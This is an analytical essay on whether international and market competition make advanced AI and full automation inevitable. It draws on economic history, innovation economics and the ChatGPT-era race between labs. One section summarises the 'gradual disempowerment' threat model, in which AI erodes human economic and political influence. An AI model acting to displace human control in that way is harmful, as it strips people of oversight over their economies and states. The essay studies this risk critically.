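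Readers can also draw opposite lessons about restraint. A government achieved a delay of two hundred years, long by any human standard, by ending competition inside its borders. The delay ended because powerful states existed outside those borders. A worldwide agreement would have no outsiders, but nobody has ever made one that limited competition so severely.

### Competition between states, 1820 to 2008

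Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tests the idea that rivalry speeds up technology, using data on how fast nearly 160 countries adopted twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. The paper argues that governments usually face lobbying against new technology from established businesses that would lose money from it, but that a government that feels threatened from abroad has a reason to resist.

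Their formal model makes this precise. A government chooses its level of support for a new technology, s, anywhere from 0 (it actively blocks the technology) to 1. In equilibrium it chooses the s that maximizes

3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

V is the expected payoff from disputes with other countries, which improves as technology makes the country stronger. τ measures how competitive the international system is. g_f stands for established firms, which lose as government support, s, rises, and g_c stands for consumers, who gain. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers would all suffer if the country lost a dispute. A higher τ makes extra support more valuable to all three, so the government chooses a higher s.

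Milner and Solstad measure competition by how power is distributed among states. They take each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use, and combine the shares into an index of concentration. The index is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has everything. In a world of 150 states, it would be about 0.31 if ten equally powerful states held everything. The actual values ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. The theory predicts faster adoption when the index is lower, meaning that states are more evenly matched.

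When concentration falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in the use of a technology rises from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Over twenty years, use per person would grow 3.1-fold instead of 2.3-fold. The effect was about a fifth stronger when the researchers left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign threat. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but adoption didn't help to predict concentration. This pattern, known as Granger causality, is some evidence that the changes in concentration came first, though a third factor could have caused both.

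Sweden's railways show how a government might change its mind. Parliament had refused to pay for railways for over 25 years, and private attempts to build them had failed. In October 1853 the Crimean War broke out, and foreign relations dominated the parliamentary session that began in late November. The politician Johan August Gripenstedt compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. By the early 1870s the state was spending nearly 15% of its revenue on railways. Members of parliament had known for years that railways could move troops, so no new discovery explains the timing.

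The study has less statistical power than 80,000 observations would normally provide, because every country has the same concentration value in a given year. That leaves only 188 values, each close to the one before. The index also includes steel and energy, which themselves depend on technology, although the result holds without them. The study provides little evidence about a world without serious competition, because the data include no such year. By the same estimate, adoption would still grow by about 2.9% a year if concentration were one standard deviation above average. Rivalry seems to have accelerated the spread of technology in this period without being its only cause.

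Milner and Solstad study the adoption of technologies rather than their invention, which is a more serious limitation when applying their work to the singularity. They found no link between concentration and the rate at which people invented the twenty technologies. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that governments would hurry to use self-improving machines once a rival had them. It gives much less support to the claim that international competition would produce such machines.

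### Weapons over ten thousand years

The record is much longer for military technology, where the pressure to keep up should be greatest. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) uses a historical database to follow 373 societies in 35 areas of the world, from the late Stone Age to the Industrial Revolution. The researchers recorded which of 46 kinds of military technology each society used, such as particular metals, projectiles, armour, animals and fortifications, and combined these into a single score. They then tried to predict each area's score from conditions there and elsewhere a century earlier.

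World population was one of the best predictors, as Kremer's theory of growth would suggest. Others were the spread of iron and cavalry, closeness to the Silk Routes across Asia, and a language related to that of a well-armed society. More productive farming may also have helped, but this result was less reliable. The best set of predictors, together with the society's own earlier score, accounted for 96% of the variation. The earlier score accounted for much of this because technology changes slowly, but the other main predictors alone accounted for 72%.

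Turchin and colleagues found that a society's size and sophistication had no detectable effect on its military technology once their model included the other factors. They had expected large states with developed administrations to invent and adopt more weapons, since they had more people, money and organization. Arabia around 300 CE had no large state, yet it acquired much of the military technology used elsewhere in Eurasia as trade drew it closer to the Persian and Roman empires.

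This is roughly what Dafoe's theory predicts at the largest scale. A ruler's institutions mattered less than whom he had to fight. Horse archers from the steppe, for example, forced farming societies to improve their armour and walls and to raise their own cavalry.

But the study doesn't measure competition directly, and Turchin and colleagues leave that to future research. A town on the Silk Routes heard about new weapons sooner and also had more dangerous neighbours, so the result could reflect information as much as rivalry. Physical closeness alone had no effect, which is some evidence against a simple theory of arms races between neighbours. The score also doesn't distinguish a society that adopted better weapons from one whose conquerors brought them, though the theory of selection is compatible with both. And because there is only one observation per century, even a delay as long as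 Tokugawa Japan's would cover only two or three data points.

### The argument for inevitable automation

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize apply the competitive argument to AI. Their essay isn't set out as a formal proof, but its main steps are these:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones in an order that nobody chose, and people usually find it soon after it becomes possible.
2. People can give up a technology if they have a good substitute or if its benefits come slowly. If it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent its development fail.
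3. Machines can in principle perform any task, so AI could raise productivity almost everywhere, and a country that refuses it will quickly fall far behind.
4. AI that replaces workers entirely will be more competitive than AI that assists them, because human effort no longer limits how much it can do.
5. Therefore people will build AI that replaces workers in virtually all jobs, and can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

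Cleaning illustrates the fourth step. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room, but the person still has to be there. A company with a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without any human workers.

The essay also claims that full automation is desirable, because it could bring great wealth and cures for disease. Neither this claim nor the claim of inevitability implies the other. Someone could accept the five steps and still want to spend the remaining years preparing.

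Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it needs engineers and customers who believe that automation is coming and good. The essay's final appeal for people to "help accelerate the inevitable" is consistent with its claim of inevitability, since an inevitable event can come sooner or later, but it also implies that effort changes the date. Neither point makes the argument wrong, but both are reasons to check the examples carefully, particularly those for the second step, on which the argument depends most.

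### What the examples of failed control show

Barnett and colleagues contrast nuclear power, which has substitutes, with nuclear weapons, which don't. They attribute the absence of human cloning to the decades it would take to bring any advantage. They also give three cases in which governments tried to control a useful technology and failed. Catholic monarchies censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in way for the government to read messages, but encryption software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within about five years.

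In all three cases, the technology already existed and somebody wanted to limit who used it or for what. Censors licensed printers to control what was printed, and many of the monarchies they served used printing themselves. The second step is a claim about preventing a technology from being developed at all, so these cases are poor evidence for it.

They also concern things that were easy to carry or copy. A skilled mechanic could carry a machine's design across the Atlantic in his head, and anyone with a modem could download encryption software. The largest AI models need enormous data centres, whose chips come from very few factories. Governments could find and restrict these much more easily. That advantage would shrink, though, if better algorithms let people train equally capable models on far less equipment, or if someone stole a finished model.

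The essay's criterion also makes inevitability depend on how quickly the advantage arrives. Adopters with only a small advantage may need centuries to outnumber everyone else. If AI brought gains as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a country that restricted it would have time to see the results elsewhere and change course. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate such technologies, and deny only that people can do without them forever. Their position leaves open when automation comes and, to some extent, what form it takes.

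### Decisive moments

A few Cold War events make it hard to take literally the Mechanize essay's claim that human choices don't affect which technologies appear. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, is credited with opposing the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, when American ships were trying to force his submarine to the surface. A different decision in either case might have led to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have built large computers for a long time.

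War might not have followed a warning from Petrov, since other people would still have had to act on it. More importantly, these cases show that individuals can stop technological development by destroying much of civilization, or save it by declining to, but not that they can redirect it while civilization continues. Redirecting it would require a small difference to grow instead of fading.

Competition tends to limit how long any one company's decision matters. If a company rejects a profitable invention, a rival can take it up. This correction works best with many independent rivals. It works badly for a decision that affects all of them, such as a war or a worldwide agreement, because no unaffected rival remains to do the opposite. It may also be too slow if one AI developer gains a decisive lead before others can react. The competitive theory is therefore weakest for a race with very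 few participants and a very large prize, although its supporters might expect that to be their strongest case.

### The order in which technologies arrive

Even if every useful technology eventually arrives, the order can matter. Bostrom introduced the term *differential technological development* for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them. Software that finds and repairs security flaws is much more useful if defenders have it before attackers have systems that exploit such flaws. A year's difference might determine how much damage the attackers do.

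Barnett and colleagues call the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them a false one, because they expect replacement to win in the long run. Even if full automation can't be avoided, people might have more control over it when it arrives if tools that help them supervise machines are developed first. But somebody would have to pay for those tools, and competitors may neglect them if they don't bring an advantage.

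The case for replacement is also incomplete, because a thousand cleaning robots are better than a thousand vacuum cleaners only if they cost less than the people who would push the vacuum cleaners. That depends on wages, the price of robots, and taxes. Employers in most countries pay social contributions for a worker and none for a machine, so tax law accounts for part of replacement's apparent natural advantage. If machines became cheap enough, though, no plausible tax would change the outcome.

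### Automation without a fixed owner

Another reply accepts that automation is coming but denies that this determines who benefits. In this view, production has always pushed people towards better machines, but the law decides who owns them. It holds that most people lose power because they own so little of the machinery that replaces them.

North Sea oil shows how much ownership can vary under similar conditions. Norway and Britain began large-scale production there in the 1970s with much the same technology, and sold into the same competitive market. Norway's government took a large direct stake and later saved its oil income in a public fund, which is now worth well over a trillion dollars. Britain spent its oil revenue as it came in and has no comparable fund. Competition left both countries free to choose how to use the money, even though it determined fairly closely how companies drilled.

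A defender of the theory of selection can reply that forms of ownership compete too. If firms that pay out their profits to the public invest less than firms that reinvest everything, the firms that reinvest will grow faster. Norway could be generous partly because no one else had a claim to the oil under its seabed. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily might see them move abroad. Competition therefore affects who controls a technology, but usually more weakly and slowly than it affects technique, because owners of many kinds can run the same machine.

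### Can people change the competition itself?

Marx's own evidence suggests that intense competition, which the argument has so far assumed, is not a given. He reports that 26 firms in the Staffordshire potteries, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned in 1863 for a law to limit child labour. They said that competition prevented them from shortening the children's hours voluntarily and that no agreement among themselves would hold. Parliament extended the factory laws to the potteries the following year. The firms went on competing over design, quality and price, but could no longer gain an advantage by making children work more hours.

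Competition between firms depends on law in other ways too. Courts enforce contracts, patents keep competitors out for a time, and antitrust authorities break up agreements that would reduce rivalry. A government can limit competition as well as create it. In Marx's example, the 9-pence price compels every manufacturer, but a legislature can change which practices are profitable under that pressure.

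States have no legislature above them, so their competition is harder to change, though Milner and Solstad found that it does vary. They also suggest that a few dominant powers can coordinate to restrict the spread of a technology more easily than many equal ones can, and cite American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear technology. Concentrating power in fewer states might therefore give people more control over AI, but very few governments would hold that control.

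Barnett and colleagues point out that separate civilizations developed kings, bureaucracies and systems of taxation. Supporters of coordination can also use this evidence, because these institutions were invented partly to limit competition. Families and villages under one government mostly don't need to arm against each other. If civilizations naturally developed weapons, they may have just as naturally developed ways to avoid using them on their neighbours. The civilizations that survive powerful technologies may be those that learn to coordinate on a larger scale.

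This is a fair reply to anyone who treats convergence as proof of inevitability, but it has a weakness. States grew large partly because bigger and better organized ones defeated smaller ones. Humanity as a whole has no outside rival to punish it for failing to coordinate, so people can choose whether to extend cooperation to the whole world, which perhaps wasn't true of earlier steps.

### What competition favours when people are no longer needed

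Competition has often benefited people, even when nobody involved intended it, because manufacturers need customers with money and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence on people without any sudden event or deliberate seizure of power by machines. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Firms have to pay attention to what people want because people supply so much of the work and buy so much of the output.

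AI that did most work better and more cheaply than people would weaken both links. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions would react more slowly than rivals that let machines decide, and might eventually go out of business. Young people would have less reason to train for work that machines were about to take over, which would make the machines more necessary. If wages fell and nothing replaced them, people would have less to spend, and producers would cater to whoever still had money.

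Governments would face similar pressure from one another. Many extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to a *rentier state*, which is funded largely by income from resources such as oil and therefore depends less on its citizens. Automated police and armies would remove another check on governments, since human soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

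They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people are rich in absolute terms but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In *absolute disempowerment*, machines can outbid people for land, energy and materials, so people struggle to meet even basic needs while the economy grows.

Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing the machines and giving everyone an income could help, but would make people depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies with growing profits would also have more money to influence that government and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the whole process, and recommend that researchers at least begin to measure it, for example by tracking the share of large business decisions that AI makes.

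The argument is theoretical, and the evidence from oil states, its best historical comparison, is mixed. Many oil states are undemocratic, but Norway had democratic institutions before it found oil and still has them. This suggests that such institutions can survive when a state no longer depends on taxpayers for money. However, Norway still needed its citizens as workers, civil servants and soldiers, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all.

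Kulveit et al. and Barnett et al. largely agree about the pressure on firms and states to automate, but disagree about whether the results would be good for people. The Mechanize essay assumes that people would receive the wealth and the medical cures, as they generally have when competition rewarded producers for serving them. Producers had that incentive because people had work to sell and money to spend.

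If this is right, people's ability to change the rules of competition may also depend on timing. Strikers have power because their employers need them, and voters have more power when the state relies on their taxes and cooperation. In 1863 the potteries needed Parliament to restrain them, and Parliament itself depended on the country's workers. Rules that limit competition in AI would probably be easier to introduce while employers and the state still depend on people.

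## Is the market what drives AI?

American warships pushed Japan to modernize, and a nearby war led Sweden to pay for railways. In both cases, the pressure came from rival states, not a market. People who call the singularity a product of market competition make the narrower claim that companies accelerate AI because they compete for customers and investors, and that AI would advance much more slowly if they didn't. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view, naming "competition, profit, speed" as the incentives behind AI development, but supports it mainly with growth rates and the popularity of effective accelerationism in Silicon Valley. Growth rates alone don't reveal what caused the growth, and to find that out we need some idea of how AI would have developed if companies weren't racing.

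### What economists expect of markets

Schumpeter (1950), in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, argued that under capitalism, competition over new products and methods matters more than competition over prices. A small shop has less to fear from another small shop than from the supermarket that will put both out of business. He called this process *creative destruction*. Even a company with no rivals has to innovate if one might appear, because this kind of competition "disciplines before it attacks".

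Schumpeter thought that large firms with some protection from rivals had become the main source of progress. He reasoned that if rivals could copy every new product at once, its inventor would earn nothing extra, and few people would pay to develop one. He compared this protection to a car's brakes, which allow people to drive faster. He also thought that a few very large profits draw money into untested ventures. Even in the prosperous 1920s, about half of American corporations lost money, broke even, or earned too little to have justified the investment.

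In *The Free-Market Innovation Machine*, Baumol (2002) called innovation under capitalism "a life-and-death matter for the firm". In his account, a few large technology companies compete mainly through new products, so research becomes a routine expense like advertising. His main evidence is that economies hardly grew for about 1,500 years before the Industrial Revolution, whereas income per person in a typical free-market economy rose by several hundred to several thousand per cent in the 150 years before he wrote. But modern science, fossil fuels and mass education spread in the same period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of markets.

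Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that markets are likely to produce too little invention. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure inventors against failure without weakening their incentive to succeed. Knowledge costs little to copy, so inventors can charge for only part of its value. Buyers can't judge information until they see it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. These problems are worst in basic research, which mainly helps other researchers. Arrow concluded that governments or other funders who don't need a profit would have to pay for some research.

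He also compared a monopolist's incentive to invent with that of an inventor who licenses a method to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product at price p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist would sell 20 units at 80 and make a profit of 400. Competing firms would sell 40 units at 60 and make no profit. If someone finds a cheaper method, the monopolist gains only the increase in its own profit, while the inventor can charge every competing firm a fee per unit, as long as the new cost plus the fee doesn't exceed 60.

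| | Cost falls from 60 to 50 | Cost falls from 60 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's gain | 225 | 1,625 |
| Inventor's gain in a competitive industry | 400 | 2,025 |
| Society's gain at the inventor's price | 400 | about 2,240 |
| Society's gain if everyone could use the method free | 450 | 3,250 |

The monopolist gains less because part of the new profit replaces the 400 it already had. The inventor gains more than the monopolist but less than society could, and this second gap is much wider for the larger invention. Arrow tentatively inferred that markets are biased against major inventions. In practice the gap would be wider because some firms would copy the method without paying.

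In a 2004 study of American business from 1948 to 2001, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only about 2% of the value they created, while most of the rest went to consumers. A company that expected to keep 2% of an invention's value wouldn't spend $30 million to develop one worth $1 billion to society, because it would keep only $20 million.

That calculation leaves out rivals. If a competitor would otherwise develop the invention and take $15 million of the company's existing profits, developing it first is worth $35 million to the company, enough to justify the cost. Fear of losing business can therefore lead companies to do research that they would not do for the expected gain alone. Baumol accepted that innovators lose much of the benefit to others, but doubted that this reduces innovation as much as the standard theory implies.

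If companies need both rivals and some protection from them, a moderate amount of competition may be best. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found such a pattern among 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and competition by how small profit margins were. If c is 1 minus the average margin in an industry, their preferred estimate is

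ln(expected patents) = 387.46c − 204.55c² + industry and year effects

The curve is an upside-down U that peaks at a c of 0.947, or a margin of about 5%. According to the equation, an industry with margins of 10% would produce about 36% fewer patents than at the peak, and one with no margins about 44% fewer. Innovation can also change competition, so Aghion and colleagues used the dates of privatizations, competition inquiries and the European single market to check the direction of cause, and the pattern held.

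Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are. When two companies are nearly level, competition lowers both their profits, and either can escape that pressure by innovating. A company far behind earns little anyway, and fiercer competition mainly reduces what it would gain by catching up. The leading AI developers are close rivals, so the theory predicts that competition will encourage them to innovate. We can't use the equation to estimate how much, because it was estimated on profitable industries, and AI developers still rely on outside investors for most of their spending.

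These theories suggest that public or charitable money should matter most in early research, when results are uncertain and easy to copy, and that companies should be better at turning the results into products.

### States without a market

The atomic bomb is a clear case of rapid technical progress without a market. The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Companies did much of the work, but under contract, and the chemical company DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar. Nobody knew which way of making the bomb material would succeed, so the government paid for several at once. Arrow recommended that funders of uncertain research in general do the same, and drop the less promising attempts as results come in.

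Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this success helped to establish heavy government and business spending on science with military potential. Computing received a good deal of it. The Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and military orders later supported the chip industry until ordinary customers could afford its products. According to the economist John Tilton, the government bought every integrated circuit that American companies made in 1962, at an average price of $50. By 1968 it was buying 37% of them, and the average price had fallen to $2.33.

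Public money also supported early AI. The US Navy's research office paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a 1950s neural network, and from the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) funded AI laboratories at several universities. No company could have expected to profit from most of this work for decades. But public funding also depended on results, and the American and British governments both cut their support in the 1970s when the research disappointed them.

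A government can also make companies compete. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, the economist Charles Hitch described how the US Army Air Corps bought aircraft before the Second World War. Companies built prototypes at their own expense, the Corps tested them against each other, and the winner received a production contract. By about 1960, a new aircraft or missile could cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion to develop, more than a company could risk, so the Air Force chose between designs on paper and paid the winner's costs. Hitch complained that this rewarded optimistic promises and ended the competition before anyone had built anything. A government that took over AI development would face the same difficulty, because the largest projects now cost even more.

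The Soviet Union had a military motive as strong as America's, and excellent mathematicians. By 1951 Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv was running one of the first electronic computers in continental Europe. Yet at the end of the 1960s the government decided to base its main range of computers on IBM's System/360. The first copy appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the original.

Soviet engineers could build fast computers for the army and for nuclear research, but they had few other customers. A factory manager whose bonus depended on this year's output had little reason to stop production to install a computer, and no rival would put the factory out of business if it went without one. Arrow noted that the Soviet system rewarded inventors without charging the users of their inventions, which in theory was an advantage. But new methods often spread slowly even though they were free,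 because nobody had to adopt them. This supports Baumol's view that competition matters for the spread of technology as well as for its invention.

The comparison is far from perfect, because the Soviet economy was smaller, its government kept a lot of research secret, and Western countries restricted exports of advanced electronics. The Soviet Union also tested a nuclear weapon in 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957. Its government did well when it was the only customer and knew exactly what it wanted, but computers needed many customers who would find uses no planner had thought of.

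### Neural networks and video games

The AI researcher Sara Hooker introduced the term *hardware lottery* in 2020 for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) applies her argument to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Researchers had introduced many of its main ideas in the 1950s and 1980s, but they lacked the equipment and data to use them on a large scale until the 2010s. Most of all, they needed the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Companies had developed it to draw the images in video games.

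In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two gaming cards for about a week and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025) attributes the result to using more data and compute than anyone had before. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who was a technology journalist in 2012, recalls that progress sped up afterward.

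The video game market made this possible, not a race to build AI. Gamers had paid for the chips, and the researchers worked at a public university on an approach that had earned little money for decades. Without gaming, they would have had to find someone else to pay for such chips, or wait for ordinary processors to get faster. If a GPU trained a network ten times as fast as an ordinary processor of the same price, and ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, they would have taken between six and seven years to match that GPU. A rich organization could have used many ordinary processors instead of waiting. Google trained a large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012, and a year later other researchers trained one of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

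Once deep learning was ahead, investment in data and hardware strengthened its lead. Klinger and colleagues analysed AI papers on a public preprint server and found that the variety of topics had stagnated. Papers from companies covered a narrower range than those from universities and had more influence. This suggests that companies helped determine which kind of AI people built. But governments can narrow research too. Klinger and colleagues describe how early military demand committed nuclear power to a type of reactor less suitable for civilian use.

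### From counterweight to race

Rivalry over advanced AI began before there was much of a market for it. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December they and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion. By their own account, the founders were more worried about who would control AI than about who would profit from it. Their reasoning resembles Vinge's argument about states more than Marx's about manufacturers.

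Clark joined OpenAI soon after its founding and remembers it trying more and more computation. This cost more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI, which had started as a non-profit counterweight to Google, now depended on one of Google's largest commercial rivals.

The reaction to ChatGPT is the best evidence that market competition changed the pace of AI development. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. By 2021 Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, but did not release it to the general public. A chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation, and its direct answers might reduce Google's income from search ads. Google was in much the same position as Arrow's monopolist, whose new profits would partly replace old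 ones.

OpenAI, which had no search business to protect, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google acted within ten weeks because waiting had become more dangerous, much as Schumpeter's theory would predict, and it needed no scientific breakthrough to do so.

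The race also made companies more secretive. Klinger and colleagues suggest that large technology companies had published so much of their AI research partly because their main businesses were in different markets. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Arrow had warned that secrecy makes research less efficient, because people can't build on results they haven't seen. Competition therefore increased companies' spending but reduced how much they learned from one another. The extra spending probably mattered more, but nobody has measured how much the secrecy slowed research.

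### Who could pay for training

O'Neill and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. The trend began more than a decade before ChatGPT, so the race that followed its release can't have started it. But that race may have kept the trend going after training became expensive.

We can estimate when this would have happened. Suppose a leading training run cost $1,000 in 2012, roughly the price of two gaming graphics cards, the compute per run doubled every six months, and the price of compute halved every two years. Every two years, a run would need 16 times as much compute at half the price per unit, so its cost would rise eightfold.

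| Year | Cost of a leading run (calculated) | Who could plausibly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1,000 | A university department |
| 2016 | $64,000 | A university with a research grant |
| 2020 | $4.1 million | A technology company or a rich laboratory |
| 2024 | $262 million | A very large company, its investors or a government |
| 2026 | $2.1 billion | The same, but fewer of them |

The calculation's assumptions are crude, but its result is plausible. It gives about $93 million for 2023, and Altman said that year that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Curiosity and research grants could have sustained the trend for several years, but after that somebody had to decide to spend far more than universities could.

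Much of the spending since then has come from a few companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025, and in spring 2026 they planned about $725 billion for the year, according to Financial Times figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in July that Amazon alone would now spend $220 billion. These totals include warehouses and ordinary computing, and much of the AI equipment serves customers instead of training new models. Clark said in October 2025 that the leading developers had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure only for AI training, and he expected hundreds of billions in 2026.

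$725 billion is about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money and more than three times what the US government spends on all research and development in a year.

Even if innovators keep only 2% of the value they create, that share can be large enough to attract heavy investment. If AI eventually added $10 trillion a year to world output, 2% would be $200 billion a year. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over many past innovations, and each investor in AI may hope to do better, or may fear losing an existing business. Some will probably never earn enough to justify their investment, as happened to many companies in the 1920s.

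### Without one company

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, finds that the lead in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by about four months. If one of the leading companies had shut down during this period, its rivals would probably have reached the same capability within months.

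These figures may still understate how much a single company matters. A rival can follow closely because it is equally capable or because the leader has shown it what works. Developers hire each other's staff, study each other's products and sometimes train models on the output of a competitor's model. If a rival is only four months behind partly because it copied the leader, it would have taken longer on its own.

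How much a single company matters also depends on the date. If OpenAI had disappeared in 2026, several companies would have continued with much the same plans. If it had disappeared in 2019, it is much less clear who would have spent so heavily on larger language models, or when anyone would have offered the public a chatbot as good as ChatGPT. Google had the knowledge and the money, but for some years it had good commercial reasons to wait.

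### Without the race

Epoch AI's figures can't establish what would have happened without a commercial race, because without one, no other developer would have been a few months behind.

The length of the delay would depend on who took the companies' place. On the price trend used in the calculation above, a laboratory that could never spend more than $1 million on a training run couldn't afford the $262 million run of 2024 until about 2040, when the price of compute would have halved eight times. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year, it could match the result after about four years instead of 16. But both kinds of progress would have been slower without companies, which discovered many of the better algorithms and whose orders paid for much of the improvement in chips. A government willing to spend $262 million, however, wouldn't have had to wait for cheaper compute.

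The answer also depends on how much of the market we imagine removing. Without a race to build AI, people would still have bought video games, so researchers would still have had GPUs. Without any consumer markets, computing might have developed more as it did in the Soviet Union. Removing only the race would probably have delayed today's AI by years, and removing consumer markets perhaps by decades, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate either delay.

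### What governments could replace

| What AI development used | Who supplied it | Could a government replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic methods | Mostly universities, often with public money | It already paid for much of this |
| Cheap parallel chips | Chipmakers that sold to gamers | Yes, but at a higher price and probably later |
| Very large training runs | Technology companies and investors | Yes, if it expected them to succeed |
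| Many independent attempts | Start-ups and rival laboratories | Partly, by funding competing teams |
| Hundreds of millions of users | Companies with free or cheap products | Only with difficulty |

A government could easily have afforded the early training runs, but it might not have wanted to fund them. Nobody in 2018 could calculate what a language model would be able to do with a thousand times as much compute, whereas physicists in 1942 could calculate that an atomic bomb was possible. Arrow cites Hitch's argument that governments tend to avoid risky research and to centralize decisions too much. A company with unusual beliefs needs to convince only a few investors, while a public programme usually has to convince a ministry and its scientific advisers.

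China is the obvious candidate for a state-led alternative. Jedlička writes that the Chinese state is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. In July 2017 the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2024 it set up its third national fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But the plan came after AlphaGo, a program made by Google-owned DeepMind, beat the leading Korean and Chinese players of the board game Go. Many observers think these victories helped convince Chinese officials that AI was important.

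China combines state support for AI with fierce commercial competition, so its experience provides little evidence of what either would achieve without the other. In June 2021 the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as OpenAI's GPT-3. That figure overstates the practical difference, because Wu Dao used only some of its parameters at a time. Still, a publicly supported laboratory was working on this scale well before ChatGPT. It was also following an American company's lead, and its model drew far less reaction than ChatGPT later did. Most of China's best-known models since then have come from private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

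Users would be the hardest part of the market to replace. Their payments help buy more compute, and their requests reveal where a model fails. A military programme could pay testers, but it would struggle to find as many different uses for a model as the public does. Secrecy would also keep the technology out of most workplaces, so even equally capable government systems would change the economy more slowly.

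But a state programme wouldn't necessarily be easier to stop. Investors withdraw when profits are disappointing, as they did from many AI companies at the end of the 1980s. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered. Two governments that feared each other's AI programmes might keep paying for their own long after private investors would have given up.

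## Can incentives change what kind of technology is built?

Even if nobody can stop advanced AI, people may still be able to influence what it is good at. Companies can build software that helps a nurse make better diagnoses or software that does the nurse's work on its own, and they will build whichever they expect to be more profitable. Economists have a theory of how expected profits direct invention, and much of the best evidence for it comes from energy.

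### Scarce inputs and large markets

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks proposed that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, people invent ways to use less of it, such as labour-saving machines when wages rise or more efficient engines when fuel prices rise. Later economists objected that a dollar saved on cheap materials is worth as much to a firm as a dollar saved on expensive labour, so it should make whichever saving is easiest.

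Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, looked instead at what inventors can earn in different fields, and identified two forces. Under the *price effect*, inventors favour technologies that work with a scarce input, because the goods it produces sell for more. Under the *market-size effect*, they favour technologies that work with a plentiful input, because more people will use them. Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily one input can take the place of the other. Suppose there are H skilled workers and L unskilled ones. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run ratio of technology for skilled workers to technology for unskilled workers is proportional to

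(H / L)^(σ − 1)

If the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers doubles, the ratio of technologies also doubles when σ is 2, but falls by about 29% when σ is 0.5.

The number of American college graduates grew rapidly in the 1970s, which should have made their work cheaper, yet from about 1980 their pay rose compared with everyone else's. The market-size effect may explain why. Acemoglu argues that the large number of graduates made it profitable to develop computers and software for them.

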